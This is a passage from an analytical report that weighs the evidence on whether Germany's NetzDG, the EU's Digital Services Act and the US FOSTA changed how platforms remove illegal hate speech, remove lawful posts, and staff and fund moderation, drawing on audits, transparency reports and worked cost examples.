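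With that workforce, moderation would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across the six languages with staffing figures. Exposure means likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes, as a proxy for views. English, French and German users would have had meaningful protection, and Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users almost none. The simulated moderators would have reached about a quarter of all hateful German tweets, more than the 16% that actually disappeared. So Twitter's problem was partly too few reviewers and partly, it seems, which tweets it had them review.

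Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful German-language tweets would have cost Twitter about $21 million a year (95% confidence interval $8 million to $30 million). That is about 0.4% of its 2021 revenue and less than half of NetzDG's maximum fine. At the assumed German wage of $15.15 an hour, it would pay for roughly 470 moderator positions, staffed every day of the year. If only one reviewer checked each tweet and worked twice as fast, the cost would fall to $3.4 million. Covering all eight languages would cost much more, about $400 million or 7.9% of revenue, mainly because detection works so badly in Arabic and Turkish.

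These figures include reviewers' wages but not the cost of managers, training, software or offices. They also rest on the optimistic assumption that reviewers judge correctly and act before a tweet spreads. But they allow for three reviewers per tweet, which is more than platforms normally pay for. Even if the true German cost were double the estimate, it would be under 1% of Twitter's revenue, so it is hard to argue that the company could not afford to do better.

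### Illegal posts reported under the DSA

The most direct evidence on the DSA, which allows no comparison with Austria, comes from HateAid's *Rights without reach*. HateAid, which supports people who face abuse online, ran tests between April 2024 and July 2025 in which its staff reported 301 posts and comments to five platforms. Lawyers first checked each item and included only material that was very likely illegal, such as incitement to hatred, banned symbols, insults and defamation. When a platform refused to act, staff often used its internal appeal and sometimes went on to an outside dispute body.

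After a simple report, the platforms together removed 44% of the items in 2024 and 47% in 2025. After every available appeal, they had removed 57% across the whole project. Removal rates differed greatly between platforms.

| Platform | Removed after a report, 2024 | Removed after a report, 2025 | Including internal appeals, 2024 | Including internal appeals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 65% | 41% | 78% | 44% |
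| Instagram | 29% | 40% | 52% | 40% |
| YouTube | 38% | 28% | 38% | 28% |
| TikTok | 26% | 46% | 33% | 46% |
| X | about 67% | about 67% | 74% (both years together) | 74% (both years together) |

Facebook's decline followed a January 2025 change to Meta's house rules that narrowed what counted as hateful conduct. That change should not have affected the removal of illegal posts, but HateAid found that Facebook and Instagram left up material in 2025 that closely resembled illegal posts they had removed the year before. The share of internal appeals that succeeded across all platforms also fell, from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025, and none succeeded on Instagram or TikTok in 2025. YouTube acknowledged every report but never announced a decision on 48% of them in 2024 and 34% in 2025.

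Surprisingly, X removed the largest share of reported items despite Musk's staff cuts, and it handled 70% of reports in under an hour. HateAid suspects heavy automation. Even if HateAid is right, the figures indicate that X did not stop moderating under an owner who dislikes moderation.

HateAid, an advocacy group, states that its sample is not representative. If the items were spread evenly, each platform received about 30 a year, which gives a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points either way, so some of the year-to-year changes in the table could be chance. The tests also began after the DSA applied, so they cannot show whether platforms removed a larger or smaller share of reported posts before then. They do show that platforms under the legal duty removed no more than about half of the clearly illegal posts that a specialist organisation reported to them.

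### How these findings fit together

A law can reduce the amount of hate on a platform without changing the share that the platform removes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that German right-wing users posted 1,000 hateful tweets a month before NetzDG and 900 after it, because some of them feared prosecution or a ban, and that Twitter removed 16% both times. The number left online would drop from 840 to 756. Andres and Slivko would measure a 10% fall, but an audit of the removal rate would show no change.

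Increased removal could also explain the fall. If users had kept posting 1,000 hateful tweets, Twitter could have produced the same 10% fall by raising its removal rate from 16% to about 24%. The 2022 audit could not have reliably detected an 8-point increase.

NetzDG's effects may also have faded. The tweet studies end in 2019, soon after the law's deadlines took hold and while it was still publicly controversial, whereas the audit took place in September 2022. *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) describes the law's "instant online and offline effects", but these need not last. Nobody has followed the same users, or the same kind of post, from 2017 to 2022.

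The samples also differ. The economists looked at the people and subjects most likely to draw complaints. The audit covered every subject and every kind of user, including the many hateful tweets that almost nobody saw. HateAid looked only at posts that someone had already reported, which helps to explain why X removed 67% of those posts, while only 16% of German hateful tweets had disappeared in 2022.

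The evidence suggests that NetzDG made far-right users' posts in Germany about 5% less hateful, probably more because users changed what they wrote than because moderators removed hateful posts. This matters a lot for safety investment because the platform spends nothing when users tone down their own posts. The evidence that the law made Twitter remove more hate is weak, but the data are too limited to rule out a modest increase.

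### What data would decide it

The missing evidence is a record of posts collected before anyone could delete them, both before and after a law took effect, in a country the law covers and in one it does not. The 2022 collection has the right form but covers only one day. Trained annotators would have to label the posts under both the criminal code and the platform's own rules. The record would also need to include whether anyone complained about a post, who took it down, and whether it was removed everywhere or only in one country.

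The samples needed are small enough to label. Distinguishing a removal rate of 16% from one of 26% takes about 250 hateful tweets in each country. About one German tweet in 400 was hateful in 2022, so annotators would have to read roughly 100,000 tweets per country for each period. Tonneau and colleagues labelled more than five times that number. Getting the data is harder because platforms have been restricting access, and only the companies' own logs could now supply the posts deleted in NetzDG's early years. The public DSA database does not fill the gap, because it lists what platforms removed but not the illegal posts they left up.

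The effect of the legal duty on reported posts would be easier to test. Platforms have one form for reporting breaches of their own rules and another for reporting illegal content, and only the second triggers the DSA's full duties. An organisation like HateAid could collect several hundred clearly illegal posts, report each one through a randomly chosen form, and compare the removal rates.

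## Whether firms removed too much lawful speech

A platform can reduce illegal posts by judging complaints more carefully or by deleting more of whatever people complain about. The second way costs less, and free-expression groups expected companies to choose it under NetzDG. There is little evidence that they did. Platforms delete a great deal of lawful speech, mostly under their own rules, but nobody has measured how much more they delete because of a European law. The clearest case of a law pushing lawful speech offline comes from the United States, where Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, closed its entire personals section in 2018 because of FOSTA, a law against sex trafficking.

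### Why deletion is the cheaper mistake

Under NetzDG, leaving up an illegal post could lead to a fine, but deleting a lawful one could not, as Gollatz, Riedl and Pohlmann noted in *NetzDG-Berichte* (2018).

Suppose a moderator is 70% sure that a post is lawful. The company reckons, with invented numbers, that an illegal post left online costs it €100 on average, counting the risk of a fine and the lawyers' time. Deleting a lawful post costs it €5 in annoyed users and lost advertising. Then:

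expected cost of leaving the post up = 30% × €100 = €30

expected cost of deleting it = 70% × €5 = €3.50

So the company deletes a post that its own moderator thinks is probably lawful. At these prices, it would keep a post only if the moderator were more than about 95% sure it was lawful, because the break-even point is 100 ÷ (100 + 5).

The company could also pay a lawyer €20 to settle the question, which is cheaper than leaving the post up but much more expensive than deleting it. The lawyer would be worth paying only if a wrongful deletion cost the company more than about €29 (€20 ÷ 70%). Over-removal therefore matters for safety investment as well as for free speech, because a company can satisfy the law by deleting posts, without paying for better judgment.

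The result depends heavily on the assumed €100 cost of leaving up an unlawful post. NetzDG punished bad procedures rather than single mistakes, so one doubtful post added very little to the risk of a fine. If the true figure were €1, leaving the post up would cost an expected 30 cents and deleting it would still cost €3.50, so the company would keep it. Predicting mass deletion requires assuming that companies feared fines enough to put the cost of each mistake far above what the law implied, or that they thought wrongful deletions cost them almost nothing.

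German users could make wrongful deletions more expensive for firms by suing, but few would go to court over one post when judges disagreed about when users should win. The Counter Extremism Project lists four rulings on Facebook from August and September 2018. Courts in Munich and Offenburg held that Facebook could not delete posts that were legal in Germany, while courts in Dresden and Frankfurt let it enforce its own stricter rules.

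### The first German reports

On 1 January 2018, the law's first day, Twitter and Facebook took down a post in which Beatrix von Storch, an AfD politician, accused the Cologne police of appeasing violent Muslim men. Twitter then suspended the account of *Titanic*, a satirical magazine, for mocking the post. Critics had warned about such mistakes, but by November, according to the Counter Extremism Project, the press had reported no further dubious removals of this kind.

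The companies' first reports, covering January to June 2018, did not look like mass deletion either.

| Platform | Items reported | Items removed or blocked | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21.2% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27.1% |
| Google+ | 2,769 | 1,277 | 46.1% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 10.8% |
| Change.org | 1,257 | 332 | 26.4% |

Some accounts, including those of Gollatz and colleagues and the Counter Extremism Project, give YouTube's total as 241,827, which is almost certainly a misprint with two digits swapped. Heldt and The Local's *Facebook and Youtube publish figures on usage of ‘hate speech law’* (2018) both give 214,827. Only that total fits the published rate, since the 58,297 removals would be 24.1% of 241,827.

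The three biggest networks removed between 11% and 27% of the items people reported in the first half of the year. In the second half, the removal rate fell to about 22% at YouTube and 9% at Twitter, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Facebook's own report shows its rate rising to about 35% in those months, though on only 1,048 items. The companies would presumably have removed far more if they had deleted every doubtful post.

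Facebook also took some care over hard cases, consulting outside German lawyers 54 times across 886 complaints, some of which listed several posts (*NetzDG Transparency Report*, 2018). YouTube received nearly 1,200 items a day and could hardly have done the same. Facebook had few enough complaints to do this partly because its complaint form was so hard to find.

### Deletions that never entered the count

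A removal rate cannot show whether the removals were right. YouTube removed 27% of the items reported to it, which was far too much if only 5% were illegal and too little if 40% were. Nobody outside the companies checked a sample, and people reported plenty of material unrelated to criminal law.

The count also covered only what users reported through the NetzDG procedure. Facebook removed 362 items after such complaints in the first half of 2018. The Counter Extremism Project notes that Facebook removed about six million items worldwide over the same period for breaking its own rules on hate speech. If fear of the German law made Facebook's ordinary moderators or software stricter, the extra deletions would be among the six million and missing from the NetzDG count.

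Google's *Removals under the Network Enforcement Law* later separated items YouTube removed as unlawful from those it removed under its own guidelines. YouTube's last report before the DSA displaced NetzDG probably covers the first half of 2023. People reported 193,131 items in that period, and YouTube removed 30,870, or 16%. It classified only 7,000 of these as unlawful under the German offences and removed the other 23,870, more than three-quarters, for breaking its own guidelines.

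So YouTube was mostly deleting material it had not judged criminal, in response to complaints under a law about criminal speech. That looks like large-scale over-removal by the standard of German law because YouTube's guidelines ban spam and much sexual material that the law allows. An ordinary complaint about the same videos should have had the same result, so the figures show how much stricter the guidelines were than the law, but not that the law made them stricter.

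Firms may have removed too much lawful speech. Heldt raises the possibility that companies would widen their guidelines to cover several countries' definitions of hate speech, which would remove speech that is lawful in some of them. Change.org's rules already forbade anything that broke national law. If a company rewrites its rules because of a statute, it will record later deletions as enforcement of its own rules, so counts of legal complaints will not reflect the change.

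NetzDG contained some protection against hasty deletion, but companies rarely used it. Facebook asked users to defend a disputed post five times in its first half-year under the law, and YouTube never did so in its last half-year. Google said the complaints were too vague to put to the person who had posted the video. YouTube also sent only 12 items to the independent self-regulation body. Either there were few hard cases, or moderators settled them quickly without help.

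### The study of vanished comments

The most quoted evidence of over-removal is The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024). It covered ten large Facebook pages and ten YouTube channels in each of Germany, France and Sweden, half belonging to media outlets and half to politicians or parties. For two weeks in June and July 2023, the researchers recorded the comments on new posts every eight to ten minutes, and afterwards checked which had disappeared. Of 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 (3.4%) were gone.

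Lawyers from each country then judged whether the vanished comments were illegal, using random samples of 1,000 for each platform in Germany and France and all 1,624 vanished comments in Sweden. Native speakers sorted the lawful comments into types. The largest type everywhere was "general expressions of opinion", meaning intelligible comments that contained no attacks on anyone and no advertising, such as a German comment calling the climate crisis a fantasy. These made up 56% to 83% of the vanished comments, depending on the country and platform.

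The last column below multiplies the study's own rates to show how many lawful comments disappeared for every 1,000 that people posted.

| Platform and country | Comments that vanished | Vanished comments that were illegal | Lawful comments lost per 1,000 posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Germany | 0.58% | 0.3% | 6 |
| Facebook, France | 1.19% | 7.9% | 11 |
| Facebook, Sweden | 0.46% | 5.4% | 4 |
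| YouTube, Germany | 11.46% | 1.1% | 113 |
| YouTube, France | 7.23% | 12.5% | 63 |
| YouTube, Sweden | 4.07% | 5.4% | 39 |

The share of deleted comments that were lawful was highest in Germany, at 99.7% on Facebook and 98.9% on YouTube. The Future of Free Speech suggests that NetzDG may be the reason and concludes that removing too much may be a bigger problem than removing too little.

The study cannot support the second claim because the lawyers never looked at the comments that stayed up. Those may have included hardly any illegal comments, or thousands.

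The share of deletions that were lawful is also a poor guide to how careful a platform is. If 300 of every 100,000 comments are illegal, a platform that removes 80% of them and mistakenly deletes 1% of the lawful ones will remove 240 illegal comments and 997 lawful ones. About four-fifths of its deletions are lawful speech, although it left up 99% of lawful comments. When illegal comments are rare, almost any moderation system will produce a similar share.

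The pattern across countries also does not point clearly to NetzDG. The German law applied to both Facebook and YouTube, but German Facebook pages lost about half as many lawful comments as French pages, which the law did not cover. Germany stood out only on YouTube, where German media channels lost 11.8% of their comments and German political channels lost 5.7%. Both groups were on the same platform and under the same law, so something about the channels must explain much of that gap. One of the media channels was Deutsche Welle, a state broadcaster that publishes largely in English for viewers abroad.

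The largest difficulty is that the researchers could not tell whether a comment's author, the page's owner or the platform had deleted it. NetzDG placed no duty on authors or page owners, so their deletions are weak evidence of its effect. The Future of Free Speech notes that Meta found 89–95% of the content it acted on in mid-2023 without a user's report, but that figure doesn't show how many of the missing comments Meta had removed.

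Published criticism of the study by outsiders is hard to find, and most of these weaknesses are visible in its own description of its methods. Jacob Mchangama, who runs The Future of Free Speech, also accepts in *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden* (2024) that page administrators or the platforms' concern for their reputation may account for some of the deletions.

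An earlier study in Denmark, which had no law like NetzDG, used a similar method on five Danish media pages on Facebook. It found that 6.2% of comments disappeared, and only 1.1% of those were illegal. This complicates the group's explanation, because it shows that very few deleted comments may be illegal even without such a law. The 2023 study does show that many comments expressing ordinary opinions are deleted from large political pages, often without any explanation to the people who wrote them. Only a quarter of the pages published their own moderation rules.

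### Appeals under the DSA

The DSA instead tries to make wrongful deletion more expensive for platforms, which would raise the €5 in the earlier example. A platform must give its reasons for a deletion, hear an appeal, and deal with an outside dispute body if the user goes to one.

Users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal procedures, according to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in the Act's first two years, so about 30% of those appeals succeeded.

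The 50 million figure probably understates the number of mistakes, because many people who lose a post never appeal. The 30% reversal rate is probably well above the true error rate, because people who think a removal was fair seldom contest it. Neither figure shows whether mistakes became more common after the law, because there is no comparable total from before it. Some companies, including YouTube, already let users appeal before the law. A high reversal rate would also be normal for a company that uses software for first decisions and human reviewers for appeals.

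The Commission also found that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, as Stieffatre reported for Agence Europe. Only about 1% removed content that someone had reported as illegal. So the direct legal duty accounts for very few of the platforms' removals, though the same caution applies as in Germany, because a company chooses how to label each decision and can include the law's requirements in its terms.

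Dispute bodies outside the companies give a more independent view of the errors. Appeals Centre Europe hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre ruled against the platform in 52% of the nearly 600 removals whose content it could examine. In one case, Facebook had deleted a Czech photographer's nude picture even though the photographer had blurred it to meet Meta's rules.

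The Centre found even more mistakes in the other direction. It reviewed over 2,100 posts that platforms had left up after a complaint and disagreed with 63% of those decisions. The contrast is sharpest for hate speech, the subject NetzDG's critics worried about most:

- Where a platform had *removed* a post as hate speech, the Centre overturned 35 of 77 decisions (45%).
- Where a platform had *left up* a post reported as hate speech, it overturned 1,006 of 1,433 (70%).

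Platforms wrongly removed some posts and wrongly left up others. This looks more like poor judgment than fear of fines, which would probably have led mostly to wrongful removals. It also fits the argument of Tonneau and colleagues that better review would reduce both kinds of mistake. But campaigning organisations sent in many of the posts that platforms had left up, and they presumably chose strong cases, so the comparison is not a fair measure of which error is more common.

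The Centre judges decisions by each platform's own rules and does not take disputes about illegal content, so a "wrong" removal here means the company misapplied its own policy. A platform that correctly enforced a very strict rule against lawful speech would win the dispute.

The headline figures from these bodies also need careful interpretation. RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body* reported that the Centre had ruled against companies in more than three-quarters of the decisions in its first report. That figure included default decisions, which the Centre makes in the user's favour when a platform fails to send the content. Defaults made up 72% of all decisions in the later report. They are evidence that companies do not cooperate, but they don't show whether the post should have stayed up.

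That lack of cooperation means platforms face little consequence for wrongful deletion. Users sent the Centre more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. The Centre's rulings do not bind the platforms, and it often never learns whether they complied. Its decisions took 65 days on average. Facebook restored the Czech photograph about three months after the dispute began. That delay is tolerable for a photograph, but a comment on an election a week away would be useless by the time it was restored.

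### FOSTA and the closing of whole sections

The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) removed part of the broad immunity that Section 230 had long given American websites for what their users post. It exposed sites to civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. It also created a federal crime of running a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with a maximum of ten years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases.

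The Senate passed the bill on 21 March 2018. Craigslist took down its US personals section within two days, although President Trump did not sign the bill until April. Craigslist said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. The closure affected people looking for ordinary dates as well as people selling sex. Reddit closed several forums about sex work the same week.

The reasoning in the moderator's example also applies to a whole product. Craigslist charged nothing for personal ads, so closing the section cost it little revenue. Keeping it would have meant checking every ad or risking prosecution, and even careful checking could not have made the ads completely safe. Facebook and YouTube could not respond to NetzDG this way, because they sell advertising against comments and videos. They also faced a much smaller threat than prison, since the penalty for a badly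 run complaints procedure was a fine of at most €50 million.

The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that federal prosecutors had brought only one case under the new offence. In 2023 a federal appeals court read the offence narrowly, as covering only people who aid and abet prostitution, but by then the personals section had been offline for five years. FOSTA shows that a law can change firms' behaviour even when it is rarely enforced, and that a firm can respond to a severe penalty by dropping the activity, without investing anything in safety.

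### What an adequate test would need

The right measure of over-removal is the share of lawful posts that a platform deletes, and how that share changes when a law takes effect. Studies so far have mostly reported the share of deleted posts that were lawful, which also depends on how much illegal material people post.

The record of posts needed to settle the question about illegal content could also be used to test whether firms removed too much lawful speech, if lawyers judged the posts that disappeared and those that stayed up without knowing which were which. Researchers would also need dated versions of each company's own content rules to see whether it had tightened them because of the law.

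Distinguishing a wrongful-removal rate of 1% from one of 2% takes only about 2,300 lawful posts in each group. These should be posts that a cautious moderator might delete, such as harsh political comments, insults and satire, because a random sample of lawful posts would consist mostly of everyday remarks that no law puts at risk.

It is probably too late to run an experiment on NetzDG, but one is still possible under the DSA, which lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms. The trial proposed above, which would send each report of an illegal post through a randomly chosen form, could also include lawful but offensive posts. If platforms deleted more of the lawful posts when they were reported through the legal form, the legal duty would have caused the extra deletions. The researchers would have to write the lawful posts themselves, so that the experiment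 did not get other people's speech deleted.

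## Whether staff and budgets grew

Facebook had about four times as many people working on safety in 2021 as in 2017, and German law accounts for little of the increase. After the DSA began to apply, X cut its moderators by more than half and TikTok cut its EU moderators by about two-fifths, while Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported roughly the same number. These counts are rough because companies largely chose their own counting methods until July 2025. Neither NetzDG nor the DSA required companies to publish what they spend on safety.

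### Facebook's expansion

In May 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced 3,000 new reviewers on top of the 4,500 who already checked reported posts. That autumn the company told the US Senate that about 10,000 people worked on safety and security, and that it would double the number by the end of 2018. By around then it was reporting more than 30,000. *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* (Wagner, 2021) puts the number at over 35,000 in October 2019 and 40,000 in September 2021.

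"Safety and security" covers much more than moderation. The 40,000 include outside contractors, and only about 15,000 of them review content, according to Meta figures cited by Social Media Today, a trade news site. Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* reports that the company blocked 3 billion fake accounts in six months and had disrupted more than 150 covert influence operations since 2017, neither of which NetzDG required.

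According to the same post, Facebook had spent more than $13 billion since 2016. Bickert put spending for 2021 alone at more than $5 billion. If Facebook had spent about $3.5 billion of that by September, it had averaged roughly $2 billion a year over the previous five years, so the budget had grown quickly. The 2021 budget was still only about 4% of the company's revenue that year.

Later totals are hard to reconcile with these. Meta has also published a figure of more than $20 billion since 2016, which fits spending of $5 billion a year up to early 2023. But in October 2024 its Canadian head of public policy told Canada's parliament that the company had invested more than $50 billion since 2016 (openparliament.ca, 2024). Going from $13 billion to $50 billion in three years would have required spending about $12 billion a year, more than twice the 2021 rate.

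The same official said that 40,000 people worked on safety and security, the same number Facebook had given in 2021. Annual spending per worker would therefore have risen from about $125,000 to about $300,000. Meta may have bought a lot of computing power for detection software, or it may have started counting more things as safety. Without a breakdown, the $50 billion is close to useless as evidence, and the 2021 figure is the last one consistent with the others.

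### How much of the rise came from Germany

Most of Facebook's announcements had a more obvious cause than NetzDG. Zuckerberg linked the 3,000 new reviewers to videos, some broadcast live, of people hurting themselves or others. The company promised to reach 20,000 while senators were questioning it about Russian interference in the 2016 US election. The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke five months later and may help explain why Facebook exceeded that target by 10,000. Advertisers probably mattered more at YouTube. Its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said in December 2017 that Google would have more than 10,000 people on such work in 2018, just after several large brands had suspended their YouTube advertising for the second time that year.

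The German law's clearest effect was on where Facebook put its reviewers. Its contractors already ran a moderation centre in Berlin before the law, and in autumn 2017 they added one in Essen with about 500 jobs. In 2018 the two centres employed about 1,200 people, roughly one in six of Facebook's reviewers, while Germany had about 30 million of its more than 2 billion users. Some of them reviewed posts in other languages, so the German-language share was smaller. Even so, Facebook probably would not have concentrated so many reviewers in Germany without the law and the political pressure that led to it.

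These numbers put a rough ceiling on the law's direct effect. Between late 2017 and October 2019, Facebook's safety and security staff grew by about 25,000. If NetzDG had caused all 1,200 German jobs, it would account for about 5% of that growth, or about 11% of the growth in content reviewers from 4,500 to 15,000. Both figures overstate the direct effect because the Berlin centre opened before the law. They could still understate the total effect if Facebook also hired people elsewhere to discourage other governments from copying Germany. Bellack's argument that executives fear regulation makes this plausible, but nobody outside the company can separate that motive from the others.

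Far fewer staff handled legal complaints. Facebook's first NetzDG report listed 65, a number that was low partly because Facebook received few complaints through its hard-to-find form.

Some of the German emphasis seems to have lasted. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* found that Meta's first reports under the DSA showed more German-speaking moderators than its user numbers would suggest, even counting Austria. Meta had more users in Italy, but INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* shows that a year later it listed 470 German speakers and 427 Italian speakers.

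The contrast was much larger at X, where 69 moderators worked mainly in German and one mainly in Italian in autumn 2024. But 67 worked mainly in French, even though France's constitutional court had struck down most of a similar law in 2020. X may simply have hired for the languages in which it received the most complaints. A proper difference-in-differences test would compare the numbers of German-speaking and, say, Italian-speaking reviewers in each half-year from 2016 to 2019, but only the companies have those figures.

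### Counting moderators under the DSA

The table gives totals for three companies from the DSA's half-yearly moderator counts, which began in late 2023.

| Period | X, worldwide | TikTok, EU | Facebook and Instagram, EU languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 2,294 | 6,287 | – |
| Early 2024 | 1,849 | 6,354 | – |
| Late 2024 | 1,275 | 4,357, without language-neutral staff | 7,752 |
| Early 2025 | about 1,490 | – | – |
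| Late 2025 | 1,059 | 3,674 | 7,704 |
| Early 2026 | – | 3,738 | – |

The columns are not comparable. X counts its whole moderation team, most of which works in English. The late-2024 entries for TikTok and Meta are sums of the language rows in INACH's overview, so TikTok's leaves out the people who check images and other material that needs no language skills. Two-thirds of the moderators in Meta's total speak Spanish or Portuguese, and many of them presumably spend much of their time on posts from Latin America.

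Comparing one company's figures over time is also risky because the counting rules changed on 1 July 2025, when the European Commission imposed a standard template and fixed half-year periods. A moderator now counts towards a language only with at least level B2, the fourth of six steps on the European scale of language ability, according to *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026) by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. The first reports under the new rules appeared in February 2026 and the second in August.

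The new rules left several gaps in how platforms report their moderators. Some platforms count a moderator who speaks Danish, Swedish and English once under each language. Few state whether their moderators work full time or a few hours a month. One company can therefore report twice as many moderators as another but buy fewer hours of review.

Older figures are even less reliable. Meta first reported 6 Danish speakers for late 2023, then revised the number to 25 after the Danish centre published a study of the reports. YouTube listed no language-neutral reviewers in its first report and 5,747 in its report for late 2024. Its total therefore rises by thousands, but most of those moderators may already have been working there at the time of the first report.

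### Cuts at X and TikTok

X's decline is too large to be explained by how staff were counted. Its first DSA report appeared a year after Musk bought the company, so it already excluded the people he had dismissed in the first months. The worldwide team then shrank by another 44% in about a year, from 2,294 to 1,275. Social Media Today calculated that X's EU audience fell by only about 6% over a similar period.

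In autumn 2024 only about 900 of X's moderators had been in their current jobs for more than a year, according to X's figures. So roughly 60% of the 2,294 moderators it had in late 2023 had left or changed jobs, and X had filled more than 400 posts with newcomers. The percentage is approximate because the rows in X's table of time in post add up to 1,329 people, 54 more than its stated total. High turnover is common in moderation, but it means that the fall in headcount understates how much experience X lost.

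In May 2024 the European Commission demanded internal documents about the cuts, pointing out that X had reduced its team by almost 20% and its coverage from 11 EU languages to 7. By October, X had cut the team by another 31%. TechStory reported that X added 211 people over the following six months, which could have been a response to the Commission, but by late 2025 the total was down to 1,059. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the €120 million fine X received in December 2025 concerned the design of its blue checkmark, among other things, and not its staffing. The DSA does not define "adequate" resources, so a company can cut its team in half without clearly breaking the law.

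X also had much less money. Its advertising revenue in the first half of 2026 was $710 million, about 70% below the first half of 2022, as Social Media Today reported from the accounts of SpaceX, which now owns X. With that loss, X might have cut moderators under any owner. Weaker moderation may also have caused part of the loss, since it gave advertisers who dislike appearing beside abusive posts a reason to leave. If Bickert is right that moderation pays for itself through advertising, X had a strong commercial reason to rebuild its team but did not.

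TikTok cut its EU moderators while its user base grew. It reported 135.9 million monthly users in the EU in October 2023, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, and 189 million in its August 2026 report, according to Social Media Today. Over the same period, its EU moderators fell from 6,287 to 3,738, or from about 46 per million users to about 20.

The counting rules changed partway through this decline, which probably explains some of it. They cannot explain all of it, because TikTok's Danish speakers fell from 27 in 2023 to 15 in late 2024, well before the new rules, and then to 11 in late 2025. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reports that in the first half of 2024 TikTok was already cutting its English, French and German moderators and adding staff who work on material in no particular language. The total still rose slightly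 that year, so this shift began before the overall cuts. The two reports under the new rules show 64 more moderators in early 2026 than in late 2025, so the decline may have stopped.

Staffing changes varied among other companies under the same law. Snapchat went from 15 Danish-speaking moderators in 2023 to 56 in late 2025, the only increase per user among the eight platforms in the Danish study. YouTube went from 18 to 24, and Pinterest from one to none. LinkedIn and X had none in either year. Data on one small language is limited evidence, but if the DSA had set an effective minimum for staffing, these companies' staffing levels would have converged.

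The cuts might have been deeper without the DSA, but there are no published counts from similar countries outside the EU to test this. Bellack's account implies that a legal duty gives safety teams a better argument in budget meetings, but at X and TikTok this was evidently not enough to protect the moderators' jobs.

### Whether software replaced the moderators

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them by software without human review. At Meta, software alone carried out 72% of Facebook's hate speech removals and 89% of Instagram's in late 2024, based on counts in INACH's overview. Almost all demotions, which make posts harder to find without deleting them, were also automatic.

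A high automated share can result from cutting moderators, even if software took over none of their work. In an invented example, software removes 80 harmful posts and moderators remove 20, for an automated share of 80%. If the company dismisses most of the moderators and the rest remove only 5, the share rises to 94%, although the software is no better and 15 more harmful posts stay up.

The published shares are also hard to rely on. TikTok's removal figures for late 2025 included comments for the first time, so they cannot be compared with earlier ones. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites research from before the new template that compared the platforms' half-yearly reports with their entries in the EU's public database. X, Facebook and Instagram described heavy use of fully automated moderation in their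 reports but recorded the corresponding actions in the database as not fully automated.

How well software can substitute for people depends on the kind of post. Software is good at detecting spam, nudity and copies of known images, and companies have strong reason to use it there. Hate speech is harder to detect, so the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues used software only to select likely cases for human review. When software is used this way, improving it makes each moderator more useful, which is a reason to keep them.

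*Trading nuance for scale*, a study of the DSA database, links automated moderation with faster decisions that apply uniformly across countries. Manual moderation tends to be slower and more specific to one country. A post that is illegal in Germany but legal in Ireland needs manual, country-specific moderation, which TikTok reduced when it cut its German speakers.

At Meta, by contrast, the number of moderators barely changed but the company acted far less often, so a stable headcount doesn't guarantee stable effort. The Danish centre cites a study by the group Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Instagram's moderation in the EU fell by 74% during 2025, after Meta loosened its rules early that year.

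None of these reports shows how much the companies spend on moderation software. If TikTok spent the wages of 2,500 moderators on better detection, its safety investment did not fall, but nothing published can confirm or rule this out. The figures support only the narrower conclusion that TikTok and X now pay for much less human moderation for their European users than they did in 2023, with little sign that X replaced it with anything else.

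### What compliance itself costs

Some of the work that remains is work the law created. The DSA does not let a platform decide appeals by software alone, so every appeal needs at least some staff time. In late 2025 TikTok received about 2.5 million appeals a month from EU users, and Facebook and Instagram together received about the same number. A moderator who handled 100 an hour, the speed that Tonneau and colleagues assumed for tweets, would get through about 16,800 in a month:

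appeals staff needed = 2,500,000 ÷ 16,800 ≈ 150 people

If each appeal took three minutes instead, TikTok would need about 750 people, a fifth of its EU moderators. Either way, this is mostly real safety work because it corrects mistakes, although some of these companies heard appeals before the Act.

Handling reports of illegal content takes fewer people. X received about 69,000 reports from Germany between April and September 2024, more than from any other country. If each took ten minutes, that would be about 11,500 hours of work, or about 12 full-time staff over six months. A demanding legal duty can therefore add very little to the payroll, which helps explain why X could cut its staff so deeply and still answer most reports within hours.

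Documentation is a separate cost. Trujillo and colleagues counted 630 million statements of reasons that the eight largest social media platforms sent to the EU database in the second half of 2025. That is more than 3 million a day, so software must write nearly all of them, and the expense is in building the system. Each company also needs an outside auditor, as well as lawyers and compliance staff for the yearly risk assessment. KPMG counted 19 services that needed an audit in the first round and six newly designated platforms that needed one in the second. The Act does not require anyone to publish the price of an audit.

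The supervisory fee is easier to bound, because the Act caps it at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income for the previous year. Meta earned about $60 billion in 2024, so its fee could not exceed about $30 million. A company that made a loss would pay nothing.

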